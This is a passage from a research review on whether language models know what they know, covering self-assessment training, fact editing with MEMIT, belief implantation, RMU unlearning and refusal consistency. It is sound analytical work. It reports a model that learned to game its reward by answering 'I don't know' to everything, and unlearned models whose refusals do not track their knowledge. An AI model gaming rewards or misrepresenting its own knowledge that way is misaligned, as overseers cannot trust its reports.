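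The level of J changed much more. The frozen component ended up predicting "can answer" for three quarters of the questions that the model got wrong, up from less than half, although held-out accuracy was almost the same after rounds 1 and 3. Anyone using a fixed cut-off would have noticed this long before the drop in AUROC. The retrained component's false "can answer" rate more than halved. Since its AUROC hardly changed, it probably also predicted "can't answer" for more questions that the model could answer, but the paper doesn't report that rate.

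These figures cover questions that the model was not taught. In each round, its accuracy on the newly taught questions rose from between 58% and 68% to at least 94%. Comparing the frozen component's judgments on those questions before and after the lesson would have directly tested whether the judgments track what the model knows. The component had never seen the questions in training, so it could not have memorised their labels. Fu and colleagues report only the model's accuracy on these questions.

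### Learning self-assessment on other questions

Park and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They taught a model invented facts, then trained it to predict its own correctness using only real trivia questions. If its self-predictions also improved on the invented facts, it could not simply have memorised which of them to mark "yes".

They trained the model with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights and favours those that score well. In each round they made 32 copies of the model and added a small random amount to each weight in every copy. They then gave the copies 256 trivia questions, asking for the answer in one conversation and for a self-prediction in another. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one point for a self-prediction that matched the result.

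| | Model says "yes" | Model says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

A copy that answered 40% of the questions correctly and judged itself correctly on 60% would average 1.00 points. The researchers converted each copy's average into a standardised score F, positive if the copy beat the average of the 32 and negative if it fell short. The new weights were

θ(new) = θ + α × (1/32) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

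where θ stands for the old weights, εᵢ for the random changes in copy i, and α for the size of the step. Changes from good copies pull the weights towards themselves, and changes from bad copies push them away. The researchers ran 750 such rounds.

They chose an evolution strategy because the reward depends on two separate conversations, and ordinary training computes its updates within a single one. Other methods still improved d′ on TriviaQA, but by less. The evolution strategy raised the d′ of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.20 to 0.93, while GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reached 0.70 and ordinary fine-tuning on "yes" and "no" labels reached 0.40.

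Both halves of the reward mattered. Rewarding only correct answers hardly changed d′. When only accurate self-predictions were rewarded, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything and to predict, correctly, that it would fail. With a smaller step size it did not go that far, but its accuracy still fell by seven points.

The jump in d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 also seems to overstate how much the model improved at ranking questions. AUROC, computed from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rose only from 0.67 to 0.75. If the assumptions behind d′ held, an AUROC of 0.67 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.6 rather than 0.20. The untrained model could already rank questions moderately well, and much of the gain in d′ seems to have come from a better threshold between "yes" and "no".

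### The test on invented facts

The researchers took the invented facts from FictionalQA. Kirchenbauer and colleagues built this dataset by having GPT-4o make up events, write documents about them in various styles, and draw questions and answers from the documents. They also asked GPT-4o each question with and without the relevant document, to identify the questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. A model's predictions about whether it can answer these questions can't come from earlier training on the facts.

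Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of the question-answer pairs and then applied the evolution strategy with TriviaQA questions. They never asked the model to predict its correctness on an invented fact during training.

| Stage | Accuracy on invented facts | Agreement between self-prediction and result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning half of the facts | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
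| After self-assessment training on TriviaQA | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

After a lesson on half of the facts, the model's accuracy was about 51%, which suggests that the test covered both halves and that the model knew nearly all of the taught half and almost none of the other. If so, the comparison is close to ideal, because the untaught questions act as controls with the same authorship and style as the taught ones. d′ then measures how well the model's "yes" answers separate taught questions from untaught ones. The researchers conclude that the training makes the model refer to its internal states when it judges itself.

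The agreement figures cast doubt on the strength of this result. After the self-assessment training, the model got 48.91% of the questions wrong, so it would have agreed with its results 48.91% of the time by saying "no" to every question. Its actual agreement was 48.97%. Combined with a d′ of 0.65, this implies that the model said "yes" to only about one in 800 of the questions it answered correctly, and to an even smaller share of those it got wrong. This calculation isn't in the paper either, and a misprint in one of the three figures would invalidate it. But if the figures are right, the rise in d′ probably depends on a handful of replies.

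With rates so close to zero, d′ also depends heavily on the exact shape of the normal curve's tails, and a few more or fewer "yes" replies could change it a great deal. Before the self-assessment training, by the same reasoning, the model had replied "yes" to at least two fifths of the questions. After the training, it almost never replied "yes", although it had known half of the answers.

The underlying signal may still have been present. If J was 0.3 on the taught facts and 0.1 on the others, for example, the ranking would be excellent and only the cut-off would be wrong. An AUROC would show this, but Park and colleagues give one only for TriviaQA and not for the invented facts.

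### The order of the two kinds of training

The two studies put the stages in different orders, which may explain why they seem to disagree. In Fu and colleagues' main comparison, the model could already assess itself when its knowledge changed, and its self-assessment did not follow the change. In the FictionalQA experiment, the model learned the new facts first, and self-assessment training started from weights that already contained them. The results agree where the experiments overlap. After the small Qwen model had learned the invented facts, but before any self-assessment training, its d′ was 0.20, so teaching alone had given it little awareness of what it had learned.

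It makes sense that the order would matter, because judgment training connects a "yes" or "no" to whatever signals of correctness the model's hidden states contain at the time. If the model has already learned the facts, the training can adjust to the form they take. Teaching facts later changes the hidden states, and the old connection may fit them less well. The slow decline of the frozen component is consistent with this, as is the component that Wang and colleagues trained to work on one copy of a model and fail on another.

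The studies differ on where in the network that connection lies. Judgment fine-tuning mostly changed the late layers in Fu and colleagues' experiments. In Park and colleagues' models, the largest 10% of weight changes produced more than half of the gain in d′, and those changes were spread fairly evenly across all the layers. Both findings could be true, since the training methods were very different.

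Even a clear success on the invented facts would not show what the model had learned to detect. A model that judged by the consistency of its answers would pass the FictionalQA test, because answers to taught questions are likely to be consistent and guesses about untaught ones are likely to vary. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict their correctness before answering. On questions unlike the training data, the predictions followed the consistency of the models' answers and not their accuracy. A model that had only learned to recognize questions it had seen before would also pass the test.

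Neither study trained a model's self-assessment first, then taught the model a randomly chosen half of a set of new facts, and then compared J on the two halves without further judgment training. That order matters most for a system in use. Fu and colleagues' second and third rounds come close, since they produced the models needed for this test. A researcher would still need to measure the frozen component's J on the newly taught questions and on a random set that the round left out.

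## Editing and removing facts

Fine-tuning a model on thousands of short answers can change how readily it says "yes" as well as what it knows. Model editing requires much less training. If J depends on the answer a model retrieves, J should change after an edit. Unlearning allows the opposite test, since J should fall when a model loses a fact.

### How MEMIT changes a fact

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport" and "basketball". Their method, MEMIT, relies on an account of how language models recall such facts. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its early layers gather the name into the hidden state at the name's last token. Feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, then add facts about Jordan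 to that state, and later layers extract the answer from it. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the researchers traced the feed-forward step to layers 3 to 8.

The method first finds a hidden state that would make the model answer "baseball". It adds a vector to the state h at the last token of the name in layer 8, then adjusts the vector by gradient descent until "baseball" becomes very probable. This is done with several random pieces of text in front of the prompt, so that the result doesn't depend on one context. The new state is called z, and the weights have not changed yet.

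They then change the weights so that the model produces z by itself. Each feed-forward block ends in a weight matrix W, which works roughly like a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject (the key) goes in, and a vector of information about the subject (the value) comes out. For each new fact, the researchers calculate the difference r between the value they want and the value W currently gives. If K holds the keys for all the new facts and R holds the differences, the change to the weights is

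Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

C summarises the keys that the layer already handles, estimated from a sample of inputs, and it limits changes that would disturb existing facts. In a simplified case with one edit, where C has the same strength c in every direction, the output for the edited subject changes by r × |k|²/(c + |k|²), and the output for another subject with key k′ changes by r × (k·k′)/(c + |k|²). With |k|² = 4 and c = 1, the edited subject gets 80% of the intended change. A subject whose key is perpendicular to k gets none of it, but one with k·k′ = 2 gets an unintended 40%.

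MEMIT spreads the edit over the chosen layers. In GPT-J, the change to the first of the six layers closes a sixth of the gap between the hidden state h and its target z, the change to the second closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the change to the last layer closes the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys and the gap after changing each layer, because each change alters the inputs to later layers.

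Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J. Accuracy on those facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and was 89.7% on reworded prompts. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, but such averages can hide damage from edits. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi and colleagues (2025) found that editing also distorts how a model represents entities other than the one edited, and that this harms its recall and reasoning. Control questions therefore need retesting after an edit.

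MEMIT is a promising way to test J because the edit takes effect wherever the subject's name appears, including in the yes-or-no prompt. Fu and colleagues' tracing experiment also suggested that a model forms its judgment about two-thirds of the way through the network, well after the layers MEMIT usually edits. If the judgment depends on a retrieved answer, the new answer should be available before the judgment forms.

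### The test on 200 edited facts

Fu and colleagues edited 200 zsRE facts in a single batch and measured J before and after. They used the same 1,000 TriviaQA questions both times to check for wider effects.

| | Accuracy, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 200 edited facts | 0.035 → 0.640 | 0.594 → 0.553 |
| 1,000 TriviaQA questions | 0.633 → 0.627 | 0.726 → 0.709 |

They conclude that self-assessment fails to track knowledge after editing too, but the fall in AUROC isn't established. An accuracy of 0.035 on 200 questions means seven correct answers, so the AUROC before the edit depends on how J ranked those seven against the other 193. A standard formula puts the standard error of AUROC at about 0.12 before the edit and 0.04 after it. The fall of 0.041 is about a third of the standard error of the difference.

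The AUROC after the edit is more informative. It compares the 128 facts that the model got right, nearly all of them because of the edit, with the 72 that it still got wrong. If J had followed the edits closely, it would have been higher on most of the 128 than on the 72, and AUROC would have been near 1. AUROC was 0.553, with a 95% range of roughly 0.47 to 0.64, so J distinguished successful edits from failed ones weakly, if at all.

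That result doesn't show whether J stayed low on all 200 facts or rose on all of them, including those where the edit failed. Fu and colleagues don't report the error rates for the edited facts that would show this. The TriviaQA questions also can't serve as matched controls, because they come from a different dataset and the model got 63% of them right when it got 3.5% of the zsRE questions right. They do show that the edit did little general harm.

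The paper does not say which model the researchers edited in this test, or whether the new answers were true. Meng and colleagues used zsRE to add true facts, but other researchers use it to implant false ones. If the answers were false, a low J after a successful edit might be justified.

### Answer probability after an edit

A model could judge itself by the probability of its own answer, as Binder and colleagues proposed. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tested in ten open models whether editing raises that probability in line with accuracy. This is a separate question from whether editing changes J. The paper measures confidence as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer with two tokens at 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.4. No model was asked to predict whether its answer would be right.

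The researchers implanted false facts, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, using three methods. ROME, an earlier method from some of MEMIT's developers, edits one fact at a time in a single layer. MEND uses a small trained network to turn an ordinary training update into a more targeted one. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. They scored the original model against the true answer and the edited model against the implanted one.

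The paper's main measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to it gives the average confidence. The table shows average confidence calculated this way for ROME on reworded prompts from one of the paper's two datasets, using models that were not further trained on human preferences.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Average confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
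| Llama-2-7B | 0.184 → 0.529 | 0.152 → 0.425 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.690 | 0.127 → 0.547 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.125 → 0.673 | 0.094 → 0.516 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.178 → 0.379 | 0.163 → 0.358 |

In each case, confidence rose less than accuracy, which is the "underconfidence" of the title, but the shortfall was small compared with the rise. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose by 0.44 and confidence by 0.42. Answer probability therefore followed the edits fairly well on average in these models. Qwen2.5-7B is not in the table because it scored zero before editing on both datasets, probably due to its answer format rather than a total lack of knowledge.

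Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the shortfall arises because an edit counts as successful once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, even if its probability is well below 1. MEND often failed to implant the facts at all, and its effect on confidence was erratic. The model versions trained on human preferences tended to be more confident, and editing often left them closer to neutral.

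These averages show that an edit supplies the signal a probability-based J would need. If such a J failed to rise after a similar edit, the cause would probably not be low confidence in the new answer. Fu and colleagues' weak AUROC might be an example of such a failure, but they used a different editor and did not report answer probabilities for the edited facts.

### Giving an implanted answer and being right

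Hasegawa and colleagues' models look underconfident only if the implanted answers count as correct. Llama-3-8B gave the implanted answer to 69% of the reworded prompts, so at most 31% of its answers could have been true. Its average confidence was 55%, so it was badly overconfident when judged by the true answers.

Implanting a false fact separates two things that J might predict: whether the model will give the implanted answer, and whether its answer will be true. Suppose an edited model predicts that it will correctly answer a question about DiCaprio's citizenship, then answers "Syria". Under the definition of Y used for ordinary questions, the prediction is a false "can answer" because the answer is untrue, but a researcher who scores it against the implanted fact would count it as successful tracking.

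A "no" is just as ambiguous. The model's self-prediction might fail to reflect the edit, or it might reflect other information about DiCaprio's life that still counts against "Syria", even though the edit makes the model produce that word. The interpretation depends on how far the false fact has spread through the rest of the model's knowledge.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured this spread, which they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared a persuasive system prompt, the editing method AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the false fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

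They then tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it. For instance, a model with the false belief that people usually bake cakes at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Editing did badly on these tests, often implanting one consequence of a fact but not the others. Prompting and synthetic documents did much better. Prompted beliefs tended to collapse under pressure, but most of those from synthetic documents survived, even when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from what it really believed.

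The most implausible facts were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If such a model were asked whether its own answer about gravity was correct, its prediction could depend on which of these two tasks the yes-or-no prompt more closely resembles.

One result from Slocum and colleagues bears indirectly on self-assessment. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model refused to answer about 50% of the time, saying the event was too recent for it to know. After training on documents about false versions of those events, it refused about 20% of the time. The model had become more willing to answer questions it had information about, even though the information was false. J might rise in the same way, but J is a prediction made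 before an answer, whereas a refusal replaces the answer. Slocum and colleagues mention the refusals only to explain how they scored the answers. Training on any recent news might have reduced refusals about all recent events, and they give no refusal rate for events the documents didn't cover.

### How RMU removes knowledge

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on a model's hidden states rather than on particular answers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the two sets of text RMU needs: forget data, containing the knowledge to remove, and retain data, representing what the model should keep.

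The researcher first draws a random vector u of length 1 and fixes it for the whole procedure. Each of its elements starts as a random number between 0 and 1, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). Multiplying u by a constant c gives a target. The model then reads the forget data, and training penalises the squared distance between its hidden state at each token, in one chosen layer, and that target:

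forget loss = average of |M(t) − c·u|²,

where M(t) is the hidden state at token t. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, −1), and the target was (3, 4). The squared distance would be 0² + 5² = 25, and training would push the second number up towards 4. Real hidden states in a seven-billion-parameter model have about 4,000 numbers.

A second penalty, applied to the retain data, measures how far the hidden states have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model learns to process ordinary text as before. The researcher adds the two penalties, with a weight that sets how much retention counts. After enough training, any text on the forgotten topic produces much the same meaningless hidden state, which gives later layers little information about the text.

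RMU doesn't train the model to describe its own knowledge, but it complicates the prediction that J won't change if it depends only on a question's wording. MEMIT changes what the model retrieves for the subject's name and leaves how it processes the question largely intact, whereas RMU disrupts that processing. If the model can no longer represent the question properly, even a J that depends only on topic and phrasing could rise or fall. A fall in J after RMU would therefore be weaker evidence of self-knowledge than a fall after a well-targeted edit.

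### Refusals after unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie* tests whether models express ignorance of a topic after unlearning it. It compares nine methods from three families. One method trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions on the topic. Three related methods, RMU, BLUR and ME+GD, scramble the model's hidden states or make its outputs as uncertain as possible. The other five, including the widely used NPO, train the model to be less likely to produce the text it should forget.

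Most of the tests used Zephyr-7B and questions about hazardous biology from a benchmark called WMDP. The researchers measured accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. They also asked questions without options and counted how often the model refused or expressed uncertainty. If the model refused, they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as upheld if the model said "yes" or refused again. The table gives the main results, including those for two methods that further train an unlearned model.

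| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times | Share of refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

RMU alone gives the clearest comparison, because it involves no training to refuse. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) quotes accuracies on the four-option questions of 64.7% for the original model and 31.2% after RMU. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, the share it knows is (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75. By this calculation, which neither paper makes, the original model knew about 53% of the answers and the RMU model about 8%. The refusal rate should therefore have risen by up to 45 points, but it fell by half a point.

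Refusals failed to track knowledge here, but even the original model refused fewer than 2% of the questions, though it seems not to have known almost half of the answers. A model that refuses so rarely is unlikely to refuse much more often when it knows less. J might have fallen, for example from 0.9 to 0.6, without producing more refusals. The calculation is also rough, since picking the right option is easier than producing the answer.

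Training a model to say "I don't know" has the opposite problem. In a second model, with eight billion parameters, this training raised the refusal rate from 5.9% to 15.0% but lowered accuracy on the four-option questions only from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model had learned to refuse some questions without losing what it knew about them. When the researchers questioned its refusals, the model stood by only 35% of them.

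The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Under NPO, the second model chose it 71.0% of the time. When they replaced the option's text with "I like the weather in California", the model chose it 71.1% of the time, so it was avoiding the first four options rather than admitting ignorance.

In a later test, the extra option appeared in random positions. The original model chose "I don't know" 9.9% of the time and an irrelevant sentence about the weather 3.7%, a difference of 6.2 points. The difference was 2.8 points after RMU and 1.6 after NPO, so the model that still had the knowledge distinguished the two options better than the models that had lost it. None of the six models tested this way chose "I don't know" much more often than the 20% expected by chance.

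### Recognising a gap or learning to refuse

*Unlearners Can Lie* proposes ReVa, a method meant to train an unlearned model to recognise what it has lost. The researchers first wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons are in a particular John Smith's brain. They gave these to an RMU model and firmly instructed it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. They recorded the hidden states just before the reply began and averaged them over the 20 questions.

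They then trained the model again on the forget data, with a penalty of the same form as RMU's but with the averaged refusal state as the target instead of a random vector. The best results came from layer 18 of 32. The extra training took about six minutes on two graphics cards and hardly affected general ability. Accuracy on the forgotten topic was 30.6%, close to its level after RMU alone.

As the table shows, ReVa produced slightly fewer initial refusals than "I don't know" training, but far more of them held after the follow-up question. In a longer test, the share of questions refused fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. The follow-up question is also biased, because a model that tends to say "yes" will appear consistent. The original model refused few questions, but 83% of its refusals held, a higher share than ReVa's.

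The training target raises a more basic doubt about whether the model's refusals reflect what it knows. ReVa pushes the model towards the refusal state on every token of the forget data, whether or not the model has lost the fact in question. The model could satisfy this objective by learning to refuse a certain kind of biology question, without detecting any gap in its knowledge. By the same rough calculation as before, it knew about 7% of the answers. If its refusals reflected what it knew, it should have refused over 90% of the questions, but it refused 61%. Refusals should also be rarer on the questions it could still answer, but the paper gives only overall rates, so this can't be checked.

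One experiment seems to favour recognition. When the researchers applied ReVa to the original model, without RMU first, the model refused only 2.4% of the questions. If ReVa just attached refusal to a topic, it should have worked here too. But the training seems to have changed the model very little overall, since accuracy stayed at 64.7%. It may have been strong enough to move hidden states that RMU had already scrambled, but too weak to move those of an intact model.

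ReVa's effect also depended on the question format. When "I don't know" was a fixed fifth option, the ReVa model chose it 7.18% of the time according to one table and 3.18% according to another, both below RMU's 8.79%. A model that could detect its loss of knowledge should have shown this in both formats. The paper acknowledges that ReVa still does poorly on multiple-choice questions.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* reports that even a prompt can lower accuracy on every part of the WMDP benchmark, although a prompt removes nothing from the weights. The unlearning method RMU does change the weights, but it may block access to a fact while leaving it in other layers. *Unlearners Can Lie* did not extensively test whether further training would restore the answers.

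If a model had something like the memory monitor that Hart proposed for people, its J would stay high for suppressed facts and fall only for lost ones. J would be too high for the suppressed facts, because the model wouldn't give the correct answers.

### Partial and outdated memory

Removal is rarely complete, and a model may judge its own correctness less well on a partly forgotten fact than on one it never learned. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares models limited in different ways, including smaller size, partly degraded memory and shortened reasoning. According to its abstract, partial or outdated memory produced much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on the source of that accuracy.

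The abstract includes no numbers, model names or dataset names, and no description of how the researchers degraded memory or measured confidence. If they used answer probabilities, or asked for confidence after the answer, the result would apply to J only indirectly.

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, reports a similar pattern when the prompt supplies evidence. Giving a model one confirmed fact towards a multi-step question made confident wrong answers more common, and they disappeared only when the model had all the evidence. In Lathkar's account, the first fact commits the model to filling in the remaining steps from memory. The study removed nothing from the model, so it is comparable only as a case of partial information.

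Both results fit the view that models judge by familiarity and consistency. A model that has lost only David Soul's home city still has other facts about him that could keep J high, and a model with an outdated memory may give the old answer every time. If J followed whether the answer is correct, partial or outdated memories should not cause more overconfidence than complete ignorance.

A direct test would measure J before and after removing facts, on questions about those facts and on matched control questions. None of these studies did this. The unlearning experiments removed a whole topic and counted refusals, while Fu and colleagues measured J but added facts.

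## Self-assessment in new subject areas

Instead of teaching, editing or removing facts, researchers can change the questions. They train a model to predict its own correctness in one subject, then test its predictions in another. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues count success on such a test as evidence of introspection. They reason that links between a question's features and the chance of a correct answer are unlikely to carry over to very different questions.

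Suppose a model trained on geography learns to predict that it will get questions about small rivers wrong and questions about capital cities right. These habits won't help it predict which questions about eye diseases it will get right. If its predictions still separate the eye questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, the model seems to be using something other than the wording of the questions, most likely its own internal state.

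### Difficulty cues and answer formats

Some wording cues still work in a new subject, contrary to what this argument assumes. Obscure names, large numbers and long wording make questions hard in many subjects. As Binder and colleagues would expect, Seo and colleagues' question-only predictor lost most of its advantage over chance on topics it had not seen in training, but it kept some. A model's success in a new subject is evidence of self-knowledge only if it exceeds what an outside reader could achieve after the same training.

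A failure in the new subject doesn't show that the model lacks self-knowledge either. New questions often come in a new format. A model that has learned to predict whether it can write a correct short answer may be bad at predicting whether it will pick the right option out of four, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The cut-off between "yes" and "no" may also suit one set of questions but not another.

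Even a clear success would not show that J tracks whether an answer is true, because a J based on familiarity or answer consistency could also work in many subjects.

### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, without showing them a proposed answer. This estimate, which they called P(IK) for "I know", is a form of J. When they trained models only on TriviaQA and tested them on three other datasets, larger models had a higher AUROC on all three. But the level of the estimates was often far off, mostly too low. Training on a wider mix of questions improved the level overall, but the models then tended to be overconfident. Models also did better on datasets included in their training than on new ones, and Kadavath and colleagues concluded that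 this gap remained significant.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to elementary mathematics problems, then tested it on different types of problem from those used in fine-tuning. GPT-3 stayed moderately well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

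Lin and colleagues found that simple features, such as the size of the numbers in a problem, could not explain GPT-3's performance, and that the model had not merely learned to put its answer probabilities into words. They also found evidence that the transfer depended on representations of uncertainty that GPT-3 had formed before the fine-tuning. However, GPT-3 gave an answer as well as a confidence, so the test was easier than predicting correctness from the question alone.

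These studies showed that some self-assessment transfers. They did not settle which internal signal the models were using.

### Ten models tested on topics they had not trained on

Yax and colleagues studied this with ten open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. They split each set by topic, so no topic appeared in both the training part and the test part.

| Questions | Number of options | Topics held out for testing |
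|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 or 10 | Computer science, history, philosophy |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 4 | Ophthalmology, physiology, skin |
| Generated arithmetic | 4 or 10 | Multiplication by a one-digit number |

The models chose an option without first reasoning in writing. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Accuracy can therefore be a value such as 0.6, unlike Y, which is always 0 or 1.

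Before fine-tuning, the researchers showed each model a question with its options and asked for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly, without having it answer. On the test topics, the correlation between these estimates and accuracy was 0.04. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model together with a probe that computes a single number from the final hidden state, training both to predict the original model's accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

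The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 exaggerates the effect of training, because the researchers also changed how they obtained the estimate, from a percentage the model wrote to a number a probe extracted. Miao and Ungar's probes predicted correctness well without any fine-tuning of the model, so part of the improvement may come from the probe. The 0.04 may also be unusually low, because the researchers gave every model plain text without the chat formatting that instruction-tuned models normally receive.

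The fine-tuned copies could no longer answer questions, so strictly speaking they were predicting the accuracy of the models they came from. A good result therefore shows that a model's weights can support such predictions, but it doesn't show that the model would state them if asked.

### A formula for answer consistency

To find out what the trained estimate depends on, Yax and colleagues compared it with answer consistency as well as accuracy. They calculated consistency from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options:

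consistency = 1 − H / log(M), where H = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ).

M is the number of options, pᵢ is the probability of option i, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Fu and colleagues estimated consistency by sampling 16 answers, but this formula needs only one pass through the model.

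Suppose a question has four options and A is correct, but the model gives B a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. With natural logarithms, H is 0.168 and log(4) is 1.386, so consistency is 1 − 0.168/1.386, or 0.88, while accuracy is only 0.01. The table compares this with other cases.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D (A is correct) | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
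| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that reliably picks the wrong option gets the same consistency as one that reliably picks the right option. An estimate based on consistency would be high in both cases, while one that followed accuracy would be high in the first row and near zero in the last.

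Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models in the study, behaved like the first kind of estimator on medical questions. Its trained estimate correlated with consistency at 0.94 and with accuracy at 0.81. The estimate was about right on questions the model was very likely to answer correctly, but far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The estimate never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower.

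In arithmetic, the same model's estimate correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so it evidently differed between the model's reliable errors and its reliable successes.

### Near and distant questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic category was multiplication by a one-digit number, but the models had trained on the similar tasks of adding a one-digit number and multiplying by a two-digit one. History is much less similar to the subjects in the MMLU-Pro training set, such as chemistry and law.

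They therefore tested every trained model on all five sets of questions. For each combination, they subtracted the estimate's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive result means that the estimate correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | Held-out topics from the same set | −0.12 |
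| Arithmetic | Held-out category from the same set | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Either version of the arithmetic test | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

For models trained on arithmetic, self-predicted correctness tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in other subjects. It did not track accuracy in arithmetic for models trained on the other subjects, so arithmetic questions don't produce this result unless the model has trained on similar ones.

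The differences don't show how good the estimates were in a new subject. An estimate with correlations of 0.94 and 0.81 has a difference of −0.13, and so does one with correlations of 0.30 and 0.17, which would be far less useful.

The researchers used a small embedding model to measure the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the estimate came to consistency and the further it moved from accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. However, they first averaged accuracy, consistency and the estimates over all ten models and five training runs. A question with high average consistency is one that most of the models each answer consistently, so this result may reflect the questions themselves more than any one model's access to information about itself.

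The order in which the models learned the two signals fits the same account. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the estimates followed consistency early in training. Later they followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics.

### The model's own state and its past results

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition because the model uses a property of its own state. They describe the use of accuracy as closer to "third-person" metacognition, because the model has learned how well it does on certain kinds of question, as an outside observer could from the same records. They compare this to knowing someone's taste in films, which is little help in predicting their taste in food.

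On this interpretation, Binder and colleagues were right that a model's knowledge of which questions it tends to answer correctly is mostly specific to a subject area, and that whatever transfers to new areas comes from inside the model. But what transfers does not distinguish the model's true beliefs from false ones it holds just as firmly. Yax and colleagues suggest that there may be no internal signal that does, because training data contain errors and a model can learn a falsehood the same way it learns a fact.

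The probe might have picked up consistency only because it was placed at the network's final hidden state, which determines the answer probabilities. The researchers ruled this out by repeating the study with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but on the academic and medical questions the estimates followed consistency as closely relative to accuracy as before. In arithmetic, accuracy's advantage over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02. The effect of distance also disappeared. Using past results on similar questions therefore seems to require later layers, while consistency is available by the middle.

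The experiments did not test whether a different model could have made the same predictions. A predictor that can tell when a model will be certain, but not whether it will be right, will match the model's consistency better than its accuracy. A different model might be able to do this from the question alone, since unfamiliar terms or several plausible options tend to make a model's answers vary. Training a second model on the same accuracy records and comparing the two models' predictions on questions from distant subjects would show how much of the signal is specific to a model predicting itself.

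The ten models were also small. Most had between three and nine billion parameters, and the researchers compressed each weight to four bits. Larger models may hold more related knowledge that could reveal that a confident answer is wrong.

### From TriviaQA to other trivia

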